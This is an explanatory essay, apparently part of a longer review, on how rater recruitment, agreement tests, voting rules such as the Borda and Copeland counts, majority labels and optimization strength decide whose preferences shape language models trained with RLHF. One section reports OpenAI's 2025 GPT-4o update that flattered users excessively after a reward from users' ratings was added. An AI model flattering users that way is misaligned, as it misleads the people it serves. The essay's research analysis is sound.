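Anthropic's early raters all lived in the United States. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, recruited most of them through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They had also tried workers from other countries but judged their data considerably worse, from spot checks, not a systematic study. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, reviewed what AI companies had published about their raters and found that about 68 percent of Anthropic's were White and more than 70 percent had a degree.

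### Tests that reward agreement

Many developers also test applicants. OpenAI's researchers labeled a set of texts as sensitive or not, ranked some answers, and checked how often each applicant agreed with them. They generally looked for at least 75 percent agreement on both tasks. An applicant who labeled fewer texts as sensitive than the researchers did was therefore less likely to be hired. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, describes agreement with experts as a standard way to decide which raters to keep.

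Such a test can shrink a group's share even if nobody intends it. Suppose 80 people from group A and 20 from group B apply, and each must agree with the developer on at least 15 of 20 test questions. Members of A agree with the developer 85 percent of the time and members of B 70 percent of the time. About 93 percent of A's applicants pass but only 42 percent of B's, which cuts B's share of the pool from 20 to 10 percent. A longer test measures agreement more accurately and shrinks B's share further, to about 4 percent with 100 questions and the same 75 percent cutoff.

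Whether this is a flaw depends on the raters' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Raters may apply the developer's judgment to cases the developer has no time for, provide evidence about facts or about what their community thinks, or have some authority over the model as representatives of the public. Testing for agreement makes sense when raters stand in for the developer, because a rater who disagrees has made a mistake, but when they represent the public, it rejects people for their opinions.

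The test may not have made much difference at OpenAI. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a separate group from the same companies without testing them. Members of this group agreed with each other 77 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for the contractors who had passed the test. If the test had removed many people with unusual views, the contractors who passed should have agreed more often than the untested group. Perhaps applicants from these companies were already fairly similar.

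Bai and colleagues at Anthropic chose raters whose conversations with the model were sophisticated and varied, rather than selecting them by agreement, guessing that good writers would also be good judges. These raters agreed with the researchers only about 63 percent of the time. Selecting raters this way allows more disagreement but presumably favors educated people who write fluent English.

Bai and colleagues also had raters review each other's choices, and found that raters who often discussed difficult topics tended to have lower agreement scores, because it is harder to choose between two answers on a difficult subject. A developer who dropped raters with low scores could lose the people who ask the most demanding questions.

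### How few people can supply most of the data

Early in Anthropic's project, about 20 workers produced about 80 percent of the data, or 4 percent each on average. Bai and colleagues reviewed these workers' conversations and chose which workers they wanted to keep working with. Later they relied on around 30 selected workers for their most important tasks. Roughly half came from MTurk, which pays by the task, and half from Upwork, where Anthropic paid by the hour.

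The MTurk half supplied 80 to 85 percent of this group's comparisons in a typical week, so the average MTurk worker contributed four to six times as many as the average Upwork worker. Bai and colleagues explain that the MTurk workers signed up for more work and that their pay encouraged quicker conversations. The difference didn't reflect a judgment by Anthropic about whose preferences mattered more, but it still gave MTurk workers more influence because the training formula counts comparisons rather than people.

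The workers also wrote their own prompts, so the most active ones largely decided which subjects the data covered. The researchers discarded any comparison in which the rater expressed only the weakest available preference. Raters who often found two answers about equally good therefore contributed less than those who strongly preferred one.

The published surveys don't show which groups the most active raters belonged to. Both companies ran their surveys anonymously, and the results count each person once, no matter how much they worked. A pool that is half women will look balanced in the survey even if the five busiest raters are all men and produce most of the comparisons.

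A small group's choices can also influence other companies' models. Anthropic published about 160,000 comparisons from this project, which relied on a few dozen American raters. Meta used these comparisons, along with about 1.4 million of its own and some other public data, to train the reward models for Llama 2.

### What companies disclose now

Companies have since become much less open. Chalkidis examined the documents for six families of models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, up to GPT-5 and Claude 4 in 2025. Most of the detail about raters dated from 2022 and 2023.

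| Models | What the documents disclose about the people who compared answers |
|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | Number, hiring, tests, instructions and a survey of traits |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | No further information about hiring or traits |
| Anthropic's 2022 models | Hiring, selection, examples of instructions and a survey of traits |
| Claude 3 and 4 | Outside platforms manage workers, who select preferred answers among other tasks |
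| Llama 2 (2023) | About 1.4 million comparisons, but not how many people made them or who they were |
| Gemini | Diversity of sex, age and ethnicity considered for "certain" projects |
| Gemma and Qwen | Nothing about hiring or selection |

Meta said it tested the people who wrote example answers on grammar, reading comprehension and agreement with its guidelines on sensitive topics. Chalkidis could not tell whether Meta also gave these tests to the people who compared answers.

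Anthropic still pays workers to choose preferred answers, among other tasks, according to its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. A group's influence depends on who those workers are and how many comparisons each makes.

Chalkidis cites journalists' reports from 2023 and 2024 that companies outsource much of this work around the world, mainly to poorer countries. The companies' own documents do not acknowledge this, and commercial secrecy is one likely reason. Chalkidis also suggests that companies may have little new to report about human ratings, or that they may now rely more on data from AI models. If they do rely more on AI data, the makeup of the rater pool matters less than it did in 2022.

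### Users who vote

Ordinary users can be raters too. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reproduce a screenshot of ChatGPT asking a user to choose between two answers. They presume that OpenAI trains on these choices. On the public website LMArena, people type a request, read answers from two models and vote for the better one. Developers mainly use the votes to rank models, but researchers have also trained models on them.

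In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) compared what raters liked in seven datasets. They trained a small network to find recurring differences between paired answers, such as whether one used bullet points, and had a language model describe each difference. They then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, holding length constant. They left out questions with objectively correct answers.

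Among LMArena voters, refusing a request had the strongest effect, lowering an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. By contrast, among the workers in Anthropic's 2022 dataset, an answer that went along with a violent or illegal request was 14 points less likely to win. LMArena voters also liked jokes and an informal tone, while Anthropic's workers disliked flippant jokes and the people recruited for PRISM disliked informality.

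These differences may have causes other than the kind of person LMArena attracts. The datasets contain different prompts and answers, and Anthropic gave its workers instructions. LMArena voters also choose what to ask. Models mostly refuse requests that seem harmful, so most people who vote on a refusal have just made such a request and want an answer. Other users might approve of the refusal, but they never see it.

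A small number of votes on one subject can make a large difference. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on LMArena votes. It scored 8.9 percent on a safety test where random guessing would score 25 percent, so it usually preferred unsafe answers. They reversed the votes on up to 1,000 pairs in which one answer refused and the other typically complied with a harmful request. The score rose to 46.2 percent, with no measurable loss on other abilities. A group that supplies a tiny share of all comparisons can therefore decide how the model behaves on a particular subject if it supplies most of the comparisons on that subject.

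### The flattering update of 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the new version after users complained that it flattered them excessively. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's longer account, *expanding on sycophancy*, explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together caused the problem, and wrote that "these changes weakened the influence of our primary reward signal" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

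Suppose one reward model, trained on paid raters' choices, scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while a second, trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. The developer multiplies the second score by a weight and adds it to the first. The candid answer leads by half a point if the weight is 0.25, but the flattering answer leads by half a point if the weight is 0.75, even though the raters and their judgments are the same. When a developer combines separate rewards, a group's influence depends on the weight as well as on how many comparisons the group makes.

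Users also influenced the decision to release the update. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a report by the education company DeepLearning.AI. But users in a trial had responded well, which persuaded OpenAI to go ahead.

The episode is weak evidence about the thumbs ratings alone, because OpenAI described its assessment as early and changed several things at once. It is also unclear whether users and paid workers wanted different things. Many of the complaints came from users, who may enjoy a flattering answer when they read it but still dislike a model that flatters them every day.

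### Turnout

Rating an answer with a thumbs up or down is voluntary, as voting is in most countries, and people who don't rate may want something different from those who do. Low turnout among the poor is one proposed reason why governments respond more to the rich. *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness*, a review by Elkjær and Klitgaard, argues that if politicians respond to voters instead of to all citizens, the rich should have a similar advantage in every policy area. The review did find this pattern, but worse survey data on the poor would also produce it. In Bartels's study of the Senate, turnout explained little of the gap between how much senators responded to the rich and to the poor.

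Better evidence comes from Brazil, where many less educated voters used to cast invalid ballots by accident because they had to write in a candidate's name or number. In 1998, larger municipalities switched to electronic machines that guided voters through each step. *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health* (Fujiwara, 2015) found that the machines greatly increased the number of valid votes, mainly among less educated people, and shifted public spending toward health care, which poorer Brazilians rely on. A rating task that requires reading two long answers in English could similarly exclude people, even if it is open to everyone.

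Not taking part probably hurts a group more in AI training than in politics. Politicians can learn from polls what nonvoters want, and may court them because they might vote next time. A reward model is trained only on ratings, so people who never rate get what they want only if other raters or the developer want it too.

### Raters who share a group's traits

Political scientists call it descriptive representation when officials share traits such as race or sex with the people they represent. Several experiments suggest that this can change what officials do. India reserved the leadership of a third of village councils, chosen at random, for women. Chattopadhyay and Duflo (2004), in *Women as Policy Makers*, found that councils led by women invested more in what local women had complained about, including drinking water in both regions studied. These councils invested more in roads in West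 Bengal, where women complained about roads more than men did, and less in Rajasthan, where women complained about them less than men did.

Other researchers have run audit studies, in which they send officials nearly identical requests and change one detail. For *Do Politicians Racially Discriminate Against Constituents?*, Butler and Broockman (2011) emailed US state legislators to ask for help registering to vote, and signed each message either Jake Mueller or DeShawn Jackson. White legislators in both parties replied less often to the name that suggested a Black sender, while legislators from racial minorities replied to it more often.

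In *Black Politicians Are More Intrinsically Motivated to Advance Blacks' Interests*, Broockman (2013) then tested whether this was only about winning votes. A sender with a name suggesting he was Black asked legislators for help with unemployment benefits, and claimed to live either in their district or far away. Legislators who weren't Black replied much less often when he claimed to live far away, where he couldn't vote for them. Black legislators usually replied anyway.

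These results give some reason to expect raters from a group to serve it better than outsiders would. But the officials could use their own judgment. A council leader helps decide how to spend a budget, and nobody checks a legislator's replies against set answers. A rater who loses work for departing from the developer's labels has much less freedom. The experiments are therefore more relevant to raters who have what Coyne calls authority than to those who apply the developer's judgment.

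### Whether a representative pool is enough

Suppose group B is 20 percent of the population, and a developer recruits 20 percent of its raters from B. B then has 20 percent of the influence only if several other conditions also hold.

B's raters would have to want roughly what other members of B want. A pool can match the population by country and sex and still consist mostly of young graduates who work online in English. Testing raters for agreement makes it harder to find representative ones, because the members of B who pass are likely to be those who think most like the developer. If the developer kept hiring until B made up 20 percent of the pool, B's share would be correct, but the test would still be likely to favor those members.

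They would also have to make a fifth of the comparisons, including on the subjects where B differs from everyone else. In the earlier example, the test cut B's share of the raters from 20 to 10 percent. If each B rater who passed made half as many comparisons as each A rater, B would supply about 5 percent of the comparisons. On a prompt where 90 percent of A and 10 percent of B prefer the first answer, the trained model would give that answer 86 percent of the time. If B had supplied a fifth of the comparisons, the model would give it 74 percent of the time.

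Another condition is that the raters express their own preferences. Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to infer what the prompt's writer wanted and to follow OpenAI's instructions about which answers were better. A devout rater and a secular one who carefully follow the same instructions may make the same choice, in which case replacing one with the other would change nothing. Raters who choose inconsistently also convey less of their group's preferences to the model. Coyne adds that a representative group has authority only if the developer agrees to be bound by its choices. Raters are only advisers if the company overrules them whenever it disagrees.

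B also doesn't need a fifth of the raters to have a fifth of the influence. If B supplied 10 of 100 raters and everyone made the same number of comparisons, the developer could count each of B's comparisons 2.25 times. The result would depend heavily on which ten people the developer had hired. The developer would also need to know which comparisons came from B, and an anonymous survey of the raters cannot provide that.

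## How one reward score settles disagreement between groups

Suppose a developer gets all of this right, so that Group B supplies a fifth of the comparisons, on the right subjects, and its raters choose carefully. Training still has to turn conflicting choices into one score per answer. If there are only two answers, the one more raters prefer gets the higher score, but with three or more, the outcome depends on a voting rule the developer may never have consciously chosen.

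### Borda scores

That rule is the Borda count. An answer's Borda score is the probability that a random rater prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that Bradley–Terry training gives higher rewards to answers with higher Borda scores. According to Halpern and colleagues, Ernst Zermelo derived the key equation in 1929 while working out how to rate players in a tournament.

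The proof follows from the way each comparison pulls the two answers' rewards apart. The pulls on an answer cancel out when the formula predicts that it will win exactly as often as it really did. At that point, for every answer y,

Borda score of y = average over alternatives z of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z))))

The right-hand side increases with r(y). Every answer faces the same alternatives (counting a comparison with itself as a tie), so the same increasing function maps reward to Borda score for all of them. An answer with a higher Borda score therefore has a higher reward.

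The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any score, regardless of the scores of other answers. No real reward model meets either condition, so the theorem describes the goal of training rather than what a particular reward model does.

Suppose 55 of 100 raters (group A) rank three answers in the order a, b, c, and the other 45 (group B) rank them b, c, a.

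| Answer | Share preferring it to a | Share preferring it to b | Share preferring it to c | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 55% | 55% | 0.55 |
| b | 45% | – | 100% | 0.725 |
| c | 45% | 0% | – | 0.225 |

Answer b gets the highest reward, although most raters rank a first. If a's reward is 0, b's is 0.53 and c's is −0.99. These rewards imply that 63 percent of raters prefer b to a, but only 45 percent do. No three rewards can reproduce all three pairwise splits, so training matches each answer's average win rate but not the split for each pair. With k = 1, a model that was initially equally likely to give each answer would give b 55 percent of the time, a 33 percent and c 12 percent.

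Choosing b isn't obviously unfair, because everyone ranks it first or second, while 45 percent of raters rank a last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favoring broadly acceptable answers over those a narrow majority strongly supports. Critics object that it also favors bland answers over distinctive ones.

### Which answers the raters see

Without c, a would have scored 0.55 and b 0.45, so a would have won. Nobody likes c best, and including it changes nobody's opinion of a or b. Including it helps group B because everyone prefers b to c, but group B's raters prefer c to a. A developer can therefore shift power from one group to another by choosing which candidate answers to include, even with the same raters doing the same amount of work.

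Developers usually generate the candidate answers with a language model, which often gives the same answer in several wordings. These near-duplicates can change which group's favorite answer scores highest. Suppose group A now has 70 raters and group B has 30, with the same rankings as before. Answer a leads b by 0.70 to 0.65. Then the model adds a paraphrase of c, and raters choose between the two versions at random because they are so similar. Answer b now beats two of its three alternatives every time, which raises its score to 0.77, while a stays at 0.70. With nine versions of c, b would win even if A had 90 of the 100 raters.

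Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that standard reward training is sensitive to near-duplicates in this way. They propose weighting each candidate by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other candidate. If c and its paraphrase share the weight of one answer, a leads again by 0.70 to 0.65. The developer still has to choose how to measure similarity between answers, and a different measure could produce a different winner.

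Procaccia and colleagues also tried this on real text, with language models rating answers to a single prompt. Near-duplicates changed the rewards from standard training much more than those from the weighted version. So the problem can occur in a trained network as well as in theory, but a test with one prompt and artificial raters is weak evidence of how much it affects commercial models.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. In the example with 55 and 45 raters, if everyone in group A claimed to prefer c to b, b's score would fall to 0.45 and a would win with 0.55. This would be difficult for a paid worker who sees a few answers at a time and doesn't know what other raters want, but an organized group of users voting on a public website might manage it.

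### Taking a majority vote first

Some developers have several people judge each pair of answers and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems have used such labels. Training on these labels ranks each answer by how many others it beats in a majority vote, a method known as the Copeland rule.

In the 55/45 example, majorities prefer a to b, a to c and b to c, so the ranking is a, b, c, the same as group A's. If the developer deleted all 45 of B's raters, every label would stay the same, so B has no influence by the removal test. The rule does protect the majority from near-duplicates, since a beats every paraphrase of c.

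A majority vote also discards the margin, because 55 to 45 and 100 to 0 produce the same label. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, note that when one answer wins every time, a wider gap between the two answers' rewards always fits the data better, so the gap keeps growing until something else in the training limits it. They designed alternative training objectives that directly follow the Copeland rule and another voting rule, and tested them on artificial preferences.

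Collecting one judgment per pair, as OpenAI did for most of the InstructGPT data, keeps a minority's preferences in the labels roughly in proportion to its size. If 70 percent of people prefer brisk answers to sympathetic ones, single raters drawn at random will choose the brisk answer about 70 percent of the time across many similar prompts. If the developer instead collects five judgments per pair and keeps only the majority's choice, the brisk answer will win 84 percent of the time. The extra judgments reduce noise, but keeping only the majority's choice cuts the minority's share of the labels from 30 to 16 percent.

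*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) offers some evidence of how majority labels affect a trained network, though not a reward model. It used a dataset of about 20,000 posts, each labeled by three workers as hate speech, offensive or normal. The workers disagreed on nearly half of the posts used for training. For 43 percent of the disputed posts in the test data, every vote was for either hate speech or offensive, so the workers agreed that the post was bad but not on how bad. The researchers trained three versions of BERT, a small language model from 2018, to classify the posts.

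| Trained on | Accuracy when workers agreed | Accuracy when workers disagreed | Average confidence when wrong about hate speech versus offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 80% | 58% | 71% |
| Proportion of votes for each label | 80% | 58% | 65% |
| Each worker's labels separately | 83% | 55% | 50% |

The version trained on majority labels was the most confident in its wrong answers about posts on which people had split, as expected if majority voting makes close decisions look certain. The drop in accuracy is weaker evidence against majority voting, because the correct answer for a disputed post appears to be the majority label itself, and a two-to-one vote could easily have gone the other way with three different workers. Training on the proportion of votes didn't reduce the drop either.

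The dataset also has no information about the workers, so nobody can tell whether the outvoted ones belonged to particular groups. Muhumuza and colleagues present the extension to reward models as a hypothesis. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) gives a reason to think group membership matters. The people a statement targets are the best judges of whether it offends them, but they may be a small fraction of the raters, and a majority vote would then overrule them.

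### How optimization magnifies a majority

Even if the reward model preserves a minority's share of the choices, the next stage of training can erase it. In the earlier example, 80 raters in group A favor one of two answers 90 percent of the time, and 20 raters in group B favor it 10 percent of the time. The table shows how often the trained model gives that answer if it was equally likely to give either one before this stage.

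| Optimization strength (k) | Both groups | Without B | Without A | Influence of one A rater relative to one B rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63% | 75% | 25% | 0.8 |
| 1 | 74% | 90% | 10% | 1 |
| 2 | 89% | 98.8% | 1.2% | 2.2 |
| 5 | 99.5% | 99.998% | 0.002% | 47 |

At k = 5, removing A moves the model by about 99.5 percentage points, and removing B moves it by about 0.5. That is 1.24 points per rater in A and 0.027 per rater in B, a ratio of 47 to 1. At k = 1 the per-rater effects are equal, and at k = 0.5 each rater in B has slightly more influence than each rater in A. The raters and their comparisons are the same in every row.

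B's ratings still have a large effect on the reward model, cutting the reward gap between the two answers from 2.2 to 1.05. But at k = 5 either gap is wide enough for the trained model to give A's answer almost every time. Someone who examined only the trained model's answers would therefore see almost no sign of B's influence on the reward model.

Strong optimization can help a small, united group when everyone else is divided, though it hurts the group when the others are united against it. Suppose A's 80 raters were evenly split between the two answers, while B's 20 still favored the first only 10 percent of the time. Removing B would then move the model by 8 points at k = 1 and by 33 points at k = 5.

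*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for cases in which a trained model almost completely disregards a minority's preferences. If a developer removed the penalty for drifting from the starting model, making k effectively infinite, a 51 to 49 majority would be enough for the model to give only the majority's answer.

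They argue that collapse can happen even with the penalty, because the penalty keeps the trained model close to the starting model. If the starting model gives the second answer 99 times as often as the first, and 74 percent of raters prefer the first, a model trained with k = 1 will still give the first answer only 3 percent of the time. In this case, the model disregards the majority of raters.

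Xiao and colleagues looked for this pattern in Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023. They generated two answers to each prompt and compared the starting model's probabilities for them. One answer was usually far more likely than the other, whereas the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because the probability of a text shrinks with every word added. If so, the result is less worrying, because a model can express the same opinion in thousands of wordings, and users are affected by how often it expresses the opinion rather than by the probability of one exact text. Replacing the usual penalty with one that encourages varied answers brought the model 29 percent closer to the reward model's preferences, by the researchers' own measure.

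Their experiments used settings equivalent to k = 1, 2 and 10, so k = 5 is not extreme for research. But developers may stop training well before the model reaches the probabilities in the table. Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on one choice. Strong optimization would produce this result, but it may not be the cause, since OpenAI also trained the model in other ways.

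### Choices without strength of feeling

A comparison records which answer a rater prefers, but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. Most users benefit slightly, but students who need the grant to afford college could lose a great deal.

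Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how bad this kind of error can get. They suppose that each answer has some benefit to each user, between 0 and 1, and that

P(a user chooses y over z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s · (benefit of y − benefit of z)))

The number s measures how sharply people choose. If s is near zero, they choose almost at random, and if it is very large, they nearly always pick the answer that benefits them more, however small the difference. (The paper writes β for s, which has nothing to do with k.)

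Suppose 25 of 100 students have low incomes. Information about the grant is worth 1 to each of them and nothing to the others. Some other content is worth 0.1 to each of the other 75 and nothing to the low-income students. With s = 10, low-income students almost always choose the grant information, and the others choose the other content 73 percent of the time. The grant information gets 45 percent of the choices and therefore the lower reward, even though its average benefit across all students is 0.25, compared with 0.075 for the other content.

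Distortion is the best average benefit that any model could have provided, divided by the average benefit that the trained model does provide, in the worst possible case. A distortion of 1 would be perfect. Gölz and colleagues proved that if each rater makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) · (1 + exp(−s)) / (1 − exp(−s))

which is close to s/2 when s is large. If the share of low-income students rises to about 32 percent, choices between the two kinds of content come out even. Now suppose there are a hundred possible answers, of which one is about the grant and the other 99 are like the other content. Raters as a group split 50/50 on every pair, so the choices contain no clue about which answer is the valuable one. Collecting more comparisons from new raters wouldn't help.

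| Sharpness of choices (s) | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for the Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 25 |

The guarantee gets worse as raters choose more consistently. When raters sometimes pick the answer they like slightly less, a close vote shows that they don't care much. That information is lost when they always pick their favorite, because weak and strong preferences then produce the same votes.

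For large s, the Borda count's worst case is at least about s, twice the lowest that any method can guarantee. Nash learning from human feedback, which doesn't use a reward score, achieves this minimum. The developer trains the model until raters would prefer its answers at least half the time to those of any other model that stays equally close to the starting model. Sometimes a model can't achieve this by always giving the same answer. If a third of raters rank three answers a, b, c, another third b, c, a, and the rest c, a, b, then two-thirds of raters prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a. A model trained with Nash learning would give each answer a third of the time.

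Its guarantee holds for any starting model and any choice of comparison pairs. When a penalty or limit keeps the model close to its starting behavior, standard training has no comparable guarantee, and Gölz and colleagues show that its distortion can grow exponentially with s. In a version of their example with s = 10, one rater in a thousand gets a benefit of 1 from answer b and nothing from the other answers. Everyone else gets 1 from c, 0.1 from a and nothing from b. Answer c appears in comparisons 2,000 times as often as a or b, but the starting model almost never gives it.

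The rewards of a and b then depend almost entirely on how often they beat c. Answer b does so about 0.10 percent of the time, because a few people strongly favor it, and a about 0.06 percent. The trained model can't move far enough to give c, so it gives b, which satisfies that tiny group but leaves everyone else worse off, even though a's average benefit is 100 times as large.

Such a mismatch between the answers raters compare and the answers the model tends to give is extreme. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly standard training can do when the two are similar. Haghtalab also co-wrote a follow-up, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, with Oko, Ulichney and colleagues. They analyze training that limits how large rewards can get, and they describe RLHF more favorably, as "a Decent Utilitarian Aligner".

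A good guarantee about the average also doesn't protect any particular group. With 25 low-income students, 55 percent of choices go against the grant information, so Nash learning with no limit on drift would never provide it. The loss is a factor of 3.3, which is within the guaranteed factor of 5. In the example with 55 and 45 raters, Nash learning would always give answer a, whether or not group B was included.

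Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, demonstrate this using 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person from the ratings, then checked the results for groups defined by traits such as age, gender and coffee expertise. For the worst-served group, the best single mix of coffees would have been 1.28 times as good as the mix that Nash learning chose. Serving the four coffees equally often, without using any preference data, gave a better ratio of 1.12. Nash learning had raised the average benefit across everyone but lowered it for several groups. A method that could serve different mixes to different groups reduced the ratio to 1.08.

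The simulation assumed that people always choose the coffee they rated higher, and choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing among possible texts. But the ratings came from real people and showed how much each person liked each coffee, so the researchers could measure each group's loss directly. Developers who collect only comparisons can't do this.

Collecting slightly more data from each rater might help. Halpern and colleagues describe theoretical results showing that, under certain conditions, two comparisons from each rater provide enough information about the different types of rater to maximize whatever measure of benefit the developer chooses. The time a rater takes to decide may also indicate how strong the preference is.

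### Overruling unanimous raters

If every rater prefers answer y to answer z, the Borda count gives y the higher score, because y does at least as well as z against every other answer and beats z directly. Real reward models can violate this rule because they can't score each answer independently. They calculate scores from features of the text, so changing the weight of one feature changes the scores of many answers at once.

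A 2024 proof by Ge and others, described by Halpern and colleagues, shows that Bradley–Terry training can give a lower reward to an answer that every rater prefers. The proof covers reward models that add up a fixed set of weighted features, and a 2026 paper by Hollender and Kraiczy extends the result to more flexible ones.

For example, suppose a reward model bases its score only on length and accuracy, and 100 raters compare every pair of these four answers.

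| Answer | Length | Accuracy (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 words | 30 |
| 2 | 100 words | 31 |
| 3 | 200 words | 30 |
| 4 | 1,000 words | 90 |

Of 100 raters, 60 prefer longer answers and 40 prefer shorter ones. When two answers are equally long, everyone prefers the more accurate one, so they all prefer answer 2 to answer 1.

The best-fitting reward adds 0.19 for every extra 100 words and subtracts 0.02 for every extra point of accuracy. It therefore ranks answer 1 above answer 2, even though every rater prefers answer 2. It would do much worse on new answers. Given two 100-word answers with accuracies of 30 and 90, it would predict that raters choose the less accurate one 77 percent of the time.

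The raters' disagreement about length causes the error. They split 60 to 40 whether the longer answer has 100 or 900 extra words. A weight on length that fits the smaller difference would predict a split of 97 to 3 for the larger one. Answer 4 is also the most accurate, so training can correct the prediction by penalizing accuracy. The comparison of answers 1 and 2 works against this penalty, but only weakly, because they differ by just one point of accuracy.

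A third feature that marked very long answers would solve the problem here, and large reward models learn far more than three features. The theorems show that such failures can happen, but not how often they do. A developer could estimate this by collecting pairs of answers that raters from every group rank the same way, then checking whether the reward model ranks them that way too.

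## Experiments that change who does the rating

Most of the examples so far are calculations of how a model would change without some of its raters. A developer can test this directly by removing, reweighting or replacing a group's comparisons and retraining the model. If nothing but the raters changes, this gives better evidence of influence than political scientists can get.

### What has to stay the same

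In a fair comparison, every version starts from the same model, and both groups of raters see the same prompts and answers. Otherwise, a difference between the trained models might come from what the raters saw. The groups must also supply equal numbers of comparisons, because more data usually changes a model more. Training also involves chance, for example in the order of the data, so the developer should train each version several times with different random seeds.

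Any two sets of raters will produce somewhat different models, even if a developer picks both at random from the same population. Researchers therefore have to compare the effect of a particular group with the effect of random groups of the same size.

Suppose 100 raters compare two answers, and the trained model gives each answer as often as the raters prefer it. The first answer is preferred by 60 of the 80 raters in group A and 14 of the 20 in group B, so the model gives it 74 percent of the time. Removing B raises this to 75 percent. But removing 20 raters at random would typically change it by about two points, up or down, so a one-point change is no evidence that B matters as a group. In the earlier example, where the two groups wanted opposite things, removing B changed the result by 16 points, far more than chance would explain.

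Many experiments train a separate model on each group alone, rather than removing one group from a mixed pool. This shows what would happen if a developer replaced every rater of one kind with a rater of the other. That effect is usually larger than the group's influence within a mixed pool. In the earlier example, replacing A's raters with B's would move the model by 80 points, five times as much as removing B.

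### Letting different samples choose a model

An early test varied the raters without training a model. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) introduced a dataset in which participants rated 21 language models, all now outdated. The researchers repeatedly drew small groups of American participants, selected the model each group rated highest on average, and checked how well that model suited everyone else. They did the same with British participants.

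Some groups contained 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from a sample that resembled the US population. Others contained 100 men, 100 White people or 100 people aged 45 or older. Small groups were more likely to choose a model that suited the population badly. Groups of 100 men also tended to make worse choices for the population than representative groups of 100. Groups of 100 White people seemed to make slightly better choices for the population as a whole than representative groups did, but worse ones for people who weren't White. Even the most popular model was an American participant's favorite only 45 percent of the time when it appeared beside three others.

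The rankings also varied with where the raters lived. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places when only Americans' ratings were counted, and a small model from the French company Mistral rose seven places among Africans. But random samples of 100 people also produced very different rankings of the top ten models, so some regional shifts may be noise. Participants wrote their own prompts, and some models did better on controversial subjects than on everyday ones.

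Kirk and colleagues drew many random groups of equal size, so they could compare 100 men with 100 people in general, which most training experiments can't do. But the groups in their test could only choose among finished models, whereas ratings used in training can change a model's behavior by small amounts.

### Training on one group's ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran the fullest training experiment with real raters, reported in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. They recruited 1,095 people, about half in the United States and half in Germany, and showed each person five answers to prompts about gender. The answers came from a model without safety training, which was sometimes told to answer as an empathetic person or as a believer in patriarchy. Participants rated each answer on a five-point scale for toxicity,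 emotional awareness (whether it took the user's feelings into account) and three other qualities, producing 27,375 ratings.

Men rated the answers as 18 percent less toxic than women did, according to the paper, but this is a difference in odds. If women had an even chance of rating an answer above a certain level of toxicity, men would have a 45 percent chance. On emotional awareness, if White participants had an even chance of giving a higher rating, Black participants would have a 59 percent chance. If liberals had an even chance, conservatives would have a 56 percent chance. Americans and Germans didn't differ significantly on any of the five qualities. People within each group also disagreed a great deal. On toxicity, agreement within the groups was between 0.33 and 0.44, where 1 would be perfect.

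The researchers then used direct preference optimization to train seven small open models separately on each group's feedback, with equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' answers for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, and for emotional awareness, as either 0 or 1. The table shows averages over the seven models.

| Feedback used in training | Quality scored | Difference in score |
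|---|---|---|
| Liberals instead of conservatives | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White instead of Black raters | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Women instead of men | Toxicity | −0.035 |

All three differences were statistically significant. They were also specific to what the raters had judged. For example, using women's toxicity ratings instead of men's had no detectable effect on emotional awareness.

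Replacing every conservative rater with a liberal one increased the share of answers counted as emotionally aware by 0.049, or about five in every hundred. If conservatives made up a fifth of a mixed pool and the effect were proportional to their share, removing them would change about one answer in a hundred.

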